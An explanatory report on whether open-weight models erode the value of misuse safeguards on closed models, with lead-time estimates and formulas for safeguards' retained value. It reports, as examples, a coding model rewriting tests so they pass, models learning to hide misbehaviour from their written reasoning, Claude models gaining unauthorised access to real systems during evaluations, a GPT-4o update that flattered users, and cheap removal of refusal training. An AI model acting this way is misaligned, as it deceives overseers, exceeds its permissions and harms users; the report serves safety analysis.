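# Open-weight models and the case for moving effort from misuse safeguards to alignment

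## Open and closed models, misuse safeguards and alignment research

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's product or programming interface. Companies that develop closed models put part of their safety effort into misuse safeguards, which stop people from using a model to cause harm. They put another part into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Some people in AI safety argue that misuse safeguards on closed models lose much of their value once anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its protections, while alignment research keeps its value.

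### Weights, and who holds them

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and often images and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model's behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting them step by step to improve the outputs. Further training on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, adjusts them again. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

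The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The page includes a few lines of code that load and run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far more than a home computer's memory can hold, so most people who want to run the model need rented machines or a hosting company. Other open models are much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

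People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that open source means publishing the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and code. At one of the closed levels, customers can fine-tune a model through the developer's interface, changing its behaviour without holding the weights.

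Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, judged Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, to be the leading publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind the closed ones, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models. Other closed models near the top are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison (2026) compared all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The other main open-weight families are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM and Meta's Llama. OpenAI, otherwise a closed developer, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

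### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

Developers build some safeguards into a model before anyone uses it. They can filter out training data, such as texts on how to make pathogens more dangerous, so that the model never learns what it contains. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests by having human raters reward it for declining. They then collect "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and train the model to refuse those too.

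The remaining safeguards operate outside the model. Every request to a closed model passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can check who the customer is and limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that examine the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each looking for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can steer the reply with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

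Anthropic monitors for misuse across conversations because a request that looks harmless alone may belong to a pattern, such as one account producing thousands of political comments. Its staff look for these patterns by having software summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries. They can warn an account holder or close the account. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests indicated that spammers could use the tool to produce and distribute more spam, so the company built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

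A developer that runs a model on its own systems can also reverse an update for all its users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back.

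Developers combine these measures because each one lets some attacks through. They also protect the weights from theft, since a thief could do anything with them that people can do with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

### What publication of the weights removes

Once a model's weights are public, people can run it on machines the developer has no access to. Safeguards that depend on requests passing through the developer's computers don't work for those users.

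| Safeguard | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Survives, since the knowledge is missing from the weights |
| Refusal training | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Lost: whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring of use | Lost |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Lost to the developer; download sites and hosting companies can run their own |
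| Bans | Lost: a banned customer can run a copy |
| Correction and withdrawal | Lost for copies that people already have |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same list. Its agreement carries some weight because Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release, wrote it with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The company accepts that customer checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of use all depend on control that it gives up when it releases a model openly.

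Because of refusal training, a person who downloads a typical open-weight model and asks for help with a bomb will get a refusal. But anyone with the weights and some skill can remove that behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the removal as quick and cheap. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Most users lack the skill to alter a model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can do the work and publish the result for everyone else. Size is some obstacle, since altering or running the largest models takes expensive hardware. A business can also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on ordinary data for its own purposes.

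The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective as safeguards added after training at resisting attempts to fine-tune a model for harm. However, a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a document. Filtering also suits virology better than cybersecurity, because a developer can leave out much of virology and lose little that most customers want, while the skills needed to attack software are largely the skills needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, so the result seems to depend on how a developer carries it out.

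A developer can withdraw an open-weight model by taking down its download page. The Institute thinks this still slows the model's spread, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update but had no means of recalling the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

A developer can choose when to give up control of a model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days it could have screened requests and closed accounts as a closed developer does. Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3 in August. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging a release this way lets a developer find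 problems while it can still act on them, but does nothing about misuse that begins after the weights are published.

### Misuse, misalignment and the people who work on them

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. In an example from the essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a programmer asks a coding model for software that passes a set of tests, and the model rewrites the tests so that they pass. Training had rewarded passing tests, and the model learned to do that instead of writing the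 code the programmer wanted.

Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system causes "knowingly", which they interpret broadly enough to include a bias picked up in training. They call harm caused without such knowledge a mistake. This distinction can be hard to apply to real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluations, and an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Whether the incidents were misalignment or mistakes depends partly on whether the models had recognised that the systems were real.

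People who work on misuse focus on users. Anthropic's safeguards staff write the rules on what customers may do with Claude and test them with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety. Engineers build the classifiers, which have to judge every turn of a conversation. The company's recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* stresses how hard it can be to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones, especially in computer security, where a professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same thing. So the engineers combine the request and the reply with what they know about the account. Other staff investigate suspicious customers, follow hacker forums or try to defeat the company's own defences before someone else does. In July 2026 Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings of this general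 kind at Anthropic, including analysts for nuclear weapons, explosives, financial scams and cybercrime.

Alignment researchers mostly run experiments on models. In its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement, Anthropic asks for people to build experiments that help it "understand and steer the behavior of powerful AI systems". Much of the difficulty comes from the feedback used in training. Training produces a model that flatters if human raters prefer answers that please them, and it rewards merely plausible proofs if raters cannot tell them from correct ones. Some researchers therefore develop ways for people to check difficult work with the help of other AI systems. Others study a model's internal computations for signs of deception, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning is useful but fragile evidence, because a model trained to produce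 innocent-looking reasoning can learn to misbehave without revealing it there. Other researchers assume that alignment may fail and, borrowing from computer security, limit what the model can access, as they would for an insider they did not fully trust.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) objected to separating misuse from misalignment. He argued that misusing an AI agent means telling it to do something on its own, and that events then look much as they would if the agent had started unprompted. He proposed the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. Companies' work on the two problems can also overlap. When Anthropic set up a safeguards research team, it asked the team to develop monitoring for both misuse and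 misalignment, so money budgeted for misuse may already be paying for some tools that alignment researchers need.

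## The argument and the quantities that decide it

The case for moving effort from misuse safeguards to alignment research has five steps:

1. Soon after a closed model gains a dangerous ability, someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability.
2. People whom the closed model's safeguards block turn to the open-weight model instead, which is called substitution.
3. Safeguards on closed models therefore avert little harm.
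4. Alignment research keeps its value even when anyone can download a comparable model.
5. The next unit of safety effort should therefore go to alignment research.

The claim that safeguards avert little harm requires more than open-weight models catching up. Most of the harm must also move to the open model, and the ability must stay dangerous for much longer than the open model takes to arrive.

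The conclusion also depends on the marginal value of each kind of work, meaning the harm that one more unit of it would avert. Even if safeguards have lost two thirds of their value and alignment research has lost none, the next engineer could still avert more harm by working on safeguards, because a third of a large benefit can exceed the whole of a small one. Nor does the argument imply that companies should switch off the safeguards they have, since the first few classifiers may prevent a great deal of harm even if the next one would add little.

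### Who has made the argument

In 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued for more research on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to behave as intended when someone designs an input to make it misbehave. He was worried about bioterrorism, among other things, and cited an MIT class in which undergraduates got past chatbots' refusals and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens. Robustness doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune a model's weights, so he said his case depended on closed models having more dangerous abilities than open ones. It also depended on attackers being able to use the closed models. He expected both conditions to hold for the next few years, but he thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 percent of the output of safety-focused researchers.

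Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that misuse through a developer's interface was probably not the best problem to work on for many people who want to do the most good. He expected that doing extreme damage through cybercrime or mass persuasion would take a huge number of requests, so society would notice in time and restrict access. He also doubted that AI assistance made a bioterrorist attack that killed more than 100 million people much more likely, though he acknowledged that many people who knew more about the subject disagreed. Neither reason involved open-weight models, which he treated as a separate problem.

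Greenblatt also thought that developers could build good enough safeguards with the methods of the time, and he supported this with a calculation. Suppose a bioweapons project needs 100 requests to a model, and the developer can afford to have people review the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests. If this process has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous request, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. This assumes the requests are independent, which favors the developer, because a disguise that fools the monitoring once may well fool it again. Greenblatt's plan tried to limit this problem by keeping attackers from learning which disguises worked before the developer banned them.

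Open-weight models became part of the case in 2025, in the comments under *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team and previously worked on safety at Google DeepMind, was looking for machine learning specialists. One commenter answered that better misuse prevention at Anthropic would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would, and that most people able to do the job could do something more useful. The commenter gave several reasons:

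- Misuse poses less risk than misalignment.
- Misuse through a developer's interface is much closer to being solved, or will be much cheaper to solve.
- Solving it would prevent only a small fraction of misuse, because people can also misuse open-weight models, which the commenter placed 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and stolen models.
- Most of the risk from misuse through interfaces comes from other companies' models. Anthropic's safeguards probably won't spread to those companies, while its alignment research might.

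Of the commenter's four points, this report covers only the one about open-weight and stolen models. Someone who believed the other three would still recommend alignment research even if nobody ever published a model's weights. Evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind or catching up should therefore affect this person's advice less than one might expect.

The point about how little effort the problem takes is also weaker than it looks. A problem that takes little effort to solve is normally a better one to work on, because each unit of effort achieves more. It is a reason to work on something else only if the work will get done anyway, or if so little remains that another person would add almost nothing.

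Orr agreed that alignment was very important but replied that safeguards at one company can influence others. Another commenter thought the main case for safeguards was that the work could help with misalignment, but still thought that people worried about misalignment should, by default, prefer Anthropic's alignment science team.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, put the open-weight point more cautiously. Discussing a report that OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release, he criticised the company for breaking its commitments. But he added that "maybe" short-term misuse wasn't so frightening, and that "maybe" most of the risk came from open-weight or stolen models, since a developer can withdraw or fix a closed model once problems appear. He suggested that people more worried about how companies use models internally focus on tests relevant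 to that. His doubt is about one kind of safety testing, and is much weaker than the claim that safeguards on closed models are nearly worthless.

### What Greenblatt's numbers imply

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. His baseline was a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have high-quality safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly event. He put the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million, and thought that open-weight models of this ability would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year,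 so his total must come from a larger increase, deadlier pandemics, or both. He called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people with some competence would attempt such an attack.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of what safeguards achieve before open-weight models arrive. If closed models without safeguards were about as dangerous as open ones, perfect safeguards at every closed developer would avert about 50,000 expected deaths during a six-month lead. That could be worth a lot of effort even if it were a small fraction of the total harm from the ability. But reaching that figure requires every closed developer to use such safeguards, and Greenblatt noted that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were available at the time without them, although he couldn't rule out that these models gave substantial help with weapons.

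His estimates of the harm from misalignment are much larger. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Out of about 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his yearly figure for open-weight models and biological weapons. For someone who shares these estimates, alignment research is the better choice unless progress is extraordinarily hard. The length of the lead and the number of misusers who switch hardly affect the decision. They matter much more to someone who thinks takeover is unlikely, or who sees no way for another researcher to reduce the risk.

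Greenblatt still wanted people to press closed developers to put safeguards on their interfaces, and he wanted developers of open-weight models to filter virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. He thought that publishing models at this level of ability was probably beneficial overall, because outside researchers could use the weights for alignment work and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. But he was unsure enough about these benefits that he wouldn't campaign for publication.

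### Other conclusions from the same premise

A person can accept that open-weight models undermine safeguards on closed ones without favoring a move to alignment research. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk he gave when most of his work was on safeguards, Casper concluded that the most important use of safeguards research is to make open-weight models safer. On this view, effort should stay on misuse but go into methods that still work after a model's weights are released, such as filtering the training data.

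Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that these models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because their developers give up control of them. He also wrote that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with measures against large-scale distillation and the sale of advanced chips to China. If governments could enforce such tests worldwide, they might keep the most dangerous abilities out of open-weight models, and safeguards on closed models would then remain more useful.

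*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, challenges the argument. It agrees that open-weight models defeat the safeguards companies use against misuse, but says they also defeat the companies' protections against loss of control. Anthropic may keep control of Claude while thousands of other people run powerful open-weight models with few or no protections. If that is right, alignment research also loses value when others don't use its results. The later section on alignment research examines how much value it loses.

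The companies haven't acted on the argument so far, at least judging by their hiring. In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was offering between $295,000 and $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. This is weak evidence about the argument's merits, because companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse. Greenblatt pointed out in 2023 that a disaster caused with a company's model would threaten the company's commercial success. That would be true even if the attacker could have used an open-weight model instead.

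### How much of their value safeguards keep

A simple model illustrates how the main quantities combine. The numbers put into it below are examples, not estimates.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, and consider the next H months. An open-weight model with the same ability arrives after L months, so L is the lead. From then on, a share s of the people whom the closed model blocks switch to the open model and do the harm they had planned, while the rest give up. If attempts come at a steady rate, the safeguards keep this fraction of the value they would have had without open-weight models:

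[L + (H − L)(1 − s)] / H

For the first L months, people blocked by the safeguards have no comparable open model to switch to, so the safeguards prevent as much harm as they would if open models didn't exist. This gives the L in the formula. For the remaining H − L months, the safeguards prevent harm only from those who don't switch, which gives (H − L)(1 − s).

| Months considered (H) | Lead (L) | Share who switch (s) | Value kept | Break-even ratio |
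|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0.9 | 32.5% | 3.1 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 17% | 6 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |

The break-even ratio is how many times more harm a unit of safeguards work would have to avert than a unit of alignment research, if there were no open-weight models, for the two to be equally valuable given that these models exist. With a six-month lead and 90% switching, someone who thought safeguards work would be five times as valuable as alignment research without open-weight models should still choose safeguards, but someone who thought it would be only twice as valuable should choose alignment. The ratio assumes that open-weight models don't reduce the value of alignment research, and that they reduce the value of the next unit of safeguards work by the same fraction as safeguards overall. The second assumption may be wrong if the next unit covers a different threat.

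The formula is equivalent to 1 − s(H − L)/H. The loss is the share of misusers who switch multiplied by the share of the period in which they have something to switch to, so safeguards can keep most of their value despite a short lead if few misusers switch. With a lead of one month and a fifth of misusers switching, safeguards would keep 81% of their value over 24 months. With a lead of three months, about the gap that Raschka calculated for December 2026, and 90% switching, they would keep 21%.

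In this formula, s should measure the share of harm that moves to open-weight models, not the share of people who switch. Suppose a closed model blocks ten people. Nine are amateurs who give up, and the tenth is a skilled attacker who would have caused 90% of the damage and who switches to an open-weight model. Then s is 0.9, although only one person in ten switched. Surveys or account records that count people could therefore make safeguards look more useful than they are. They could also make safeguards look less useful than they are, if skilled attackers have little need of any model and most of the additional harm comes from amateurs who can't get a large open-weight model to run.

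### How long the ability stays dangerous

The result depends heavily on H, and the formula doesn't determine what H should be. With a six-month lead and 90% switching, safeguards keep 55% of their value over one year but only 19% over five. So two people who agree on the lead and the amount of switching can reach opposite conclusions just by considering different periods.

It is better to ask how long the ability stays dangerous. Society can prepare for many attacks with defences that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as patching software or stockpiling vaccines. D is the number of months from when a closed model gains the ability until these defences are complete. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that no harm is possible after that, that safeguards are perfect, and that everyone switches to an open-weight model as soon as one arrives.

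Without safeguards, harm would continue for D months. With them, it starts only when the open-weight model arrives, after L months, and stops when the defences are complete. The safeguards therefore avert this fraction of the harm:

min(L, D) / D

where min(L, D) is the smaller of the two numbers. If L and D are both six months, safeguards avert all of the harm, even though everyone switches, because the open-weight model arrives too late to be of use to an attacker. If the lead is still six months but defences take 36 months, safeguards avert 17%. When only some people switch, D can replace H in the earlier formula, as long as the lead is shorter than D. With a six-month lead, a 36-month D and half of the harm switching, safeguards would avert 58%.

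D differs a lot between threats. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei worried that capable models might quickly help someone turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take several years in the best case. He compared this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. A lead of a few months covers only a small part of the dangerous period for threats of that kind, but it could cover all of it for a software flaw that a vendor can patch within weeks.

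The formula holds only if defenders start work as soon as the closed model gains the ability. If they wait until attacks begin, safeguards delay both the start and the end of the harm by L months and avert none of it. The formula also favours safeguards by counting a blocked attack as one that never happens. An attacker whom a closed model blocks in month three can try again with an open-weight model in month seven. If every blocked attacker did this, a six-month lead would avert none of the harm when defences take 36 months, but all of it when they take six. So the more blocked attackers wait and try again, the more the value of safeguards depends on finishing the defences within the lead.

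Some people expect AI itself to make D short. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He thought a minor developer might publish an open-weight equivalent of a February 2027 closed model in 2028, roughly a year later. But by then, in his scenario, governments and companies would have far more capable systems, which would probably discover a terrorist group building a bioweapon and could limit the damage if they didn't. In this report's terms, he expects D to be no longer than L. The post objects that this would require surveillance of most users of open-weight models around the world, which no country could set up alone, and that AI already provides early help with biological weapons, before the systems meant to stop it are in place.

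### One ability or a moving frontier

Both formulas apply to one fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a known virus. Once open-weight models reach that level, safeguards on closed models can do little more to prevent its misuse, so further effort on that ability brings little benefit.

But closed models keep improving, and each new dangerous ability gives them a new lead over open-weight models. Suppose a new and equally harmful ability appears in closed models every six months, open-weight models match each one six months later, and everyone then switches to the open-weight models. Over 24 months, four such abilities appear, and they are dangerous for 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, or 60 months in total. Safeguards protect against each for six months, so they cover 24 of the 60 months, or 40%. For the first ability alone, they cover only 6 of 24 months,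 or 25%. As old abilities accumulate in open-weight models, the share covered across all abilities falls to 22% over four years, unless society completes its defences against the old ones.

Protection against any one ability can be temporary while safeguards as a whole remain useful. A classifier that recognises questions about one family of viruses will lose most of its value once open-weight models can answer those questions. But a team that investigates suspicious accounts, or software that links related conversations, can also help protect against the next ability. The argument for moving effort to alignment is therefore stronger when that effort would otherwise go to narrow safeguards for old abilities than when it would go to tools a developer can reuse.

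Closed models may also have a longer lead at higher levels of ability. Greenblatt expected publishing model weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or could survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they could greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons. He guessed that large companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to want to publish such models, though he noted that a developer could underestimate what its model can do. If he is right, open-weight models could fall further behind at the levels where misuse would do the most damage, and safeguards on closed models would keep most of their value there.

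Orr thinks that many open-weight developers depend considerably on distillation from the best closed models to keep up. He argues that a developer that trains its own model and is five months behind can catch up by continuing the same work, but one that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy. So if the leading companies paused, the developers that copy them would at least slow down, and the companies' lead over them would last longer than five months. Orr added that a pause might push these developers to solve the hard problems themselves, which could make them stronger competitors later.

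Most of these quantities are open to measurement or at least informed estimates, which the later sections take up as follows:

| Quantity | Section |
|---|---|
| The lead, L | How far open-weight models trail, and whether the gap will last |
| The share of harm that moves to open-weight models, s | Whether people blocked by closed models turn to open ones |
| The harm that safeguards work would avert without open-weight models | What misuse safeguards on closed models prevent and what they cost |
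| How much of the lead defenders put to use | What a lead of some months is worth |
| The time until defences are complete, D | Defences in society that work whichever model an attacker uses |
| The value that alignment research keeps | Whether alignment research still applies when open models exist |

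## How far open-weight models trail, and whether the gap will last

Measurements from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models. Tests that developers can't see in advance suggest a gap of eight to ten months. Nobody seems to have measured the gap for biological weapons.

### Turning a score into a number of months

Researchers calculate closed models' lead by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka did this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so the lead at that level was 64 days. By 3 December the figure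 had risen to 93 days, because another month had passed without a better open-weight model.

The 64 days are how long only closed models had the ability, which is L in the previous section's formulas. The 93 days are instead the age of the best open-weight performance, which rises every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Raschka's method also gives the lead only for the highest level that an open-weight model reaches. Suppose closed models reach one level in January and a higher one in April, and an open-weight model reaches both in June. The lead was five months at the lower level and two at the higher, but the method reports only the two. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts both leads. It sets thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold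 to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

Test scores are also uncertain, so researchers have to decide what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On those scores, Kimi still trailed a five-month-old model. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two may be equally capable. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open-weight model as caught up if it scores higher in at least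 5% of these re-estimates. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, its estimate of the average gap for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a gap of four months and 8 points for January to May 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Mozilla, the gap on the same index was five points on 1 September, but a single day's figure depends heavily on who released a model last.

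The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a different method and found a longer lead. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, which Z.ai released in June, with earlier American models. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 15 tests to estimate each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ, assuming that a model succeeds at a task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). GLM-5.2's estimated overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

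A single number for ability hides large differences between tests, as some of CAISI's results show:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
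| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions, so a lead calculated from that test would be close to zero. But it did significantly worse on PortBench than even Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI wrote PortBench and hasn't published it, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it matched models like Opus 4.8 as an agent. The PortBench results don't support either claim.

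*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train more directly for well-known tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. If so, the gap on private tests would be closer to the truth, and the gap in ordinary work might be larger still. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give some evidence for this in *The Epoch Brief*. They report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with tasks that had clear instructions.

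But the private figure may also be too high. OpenAI had some access to one of the private tests, and outsiders could see part of two others, which may have raised closed models' scores. Testers often run private tests on Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their data, and hosting faults can lower those models' scores. The private and public tests also differ in what they measure, since all three reasoning tests are private.

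Studies also disagree about how the gap is changing. Open-weight models clearly caught up a lot between 2023 and the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compared models with the best result of their own period, because no single set of tests stays informative for years. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 out of 100, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap has grown since then. Raschka's calculations show no such growth, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind.

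Mozilla found that closed models' lead was shrinking, as measured by the length of tasks that models can finish. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures task length by how long the task takes a person. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations have a poor record, however. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the trend in one index to predict the day the lead would disappear. On that day, Raschka calculated that the gap was still three months.

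### Cybersecurity

The most detailed study of how far open-weight models trail in a dangerous ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time of their release.

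AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit people with a technical background who know little about security, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 need an expert with at least ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had chosen the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to compare the results with earlier ones. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens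 per task.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

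AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on the simulated network seems to have been longer than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't follow a long plan. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks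 it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

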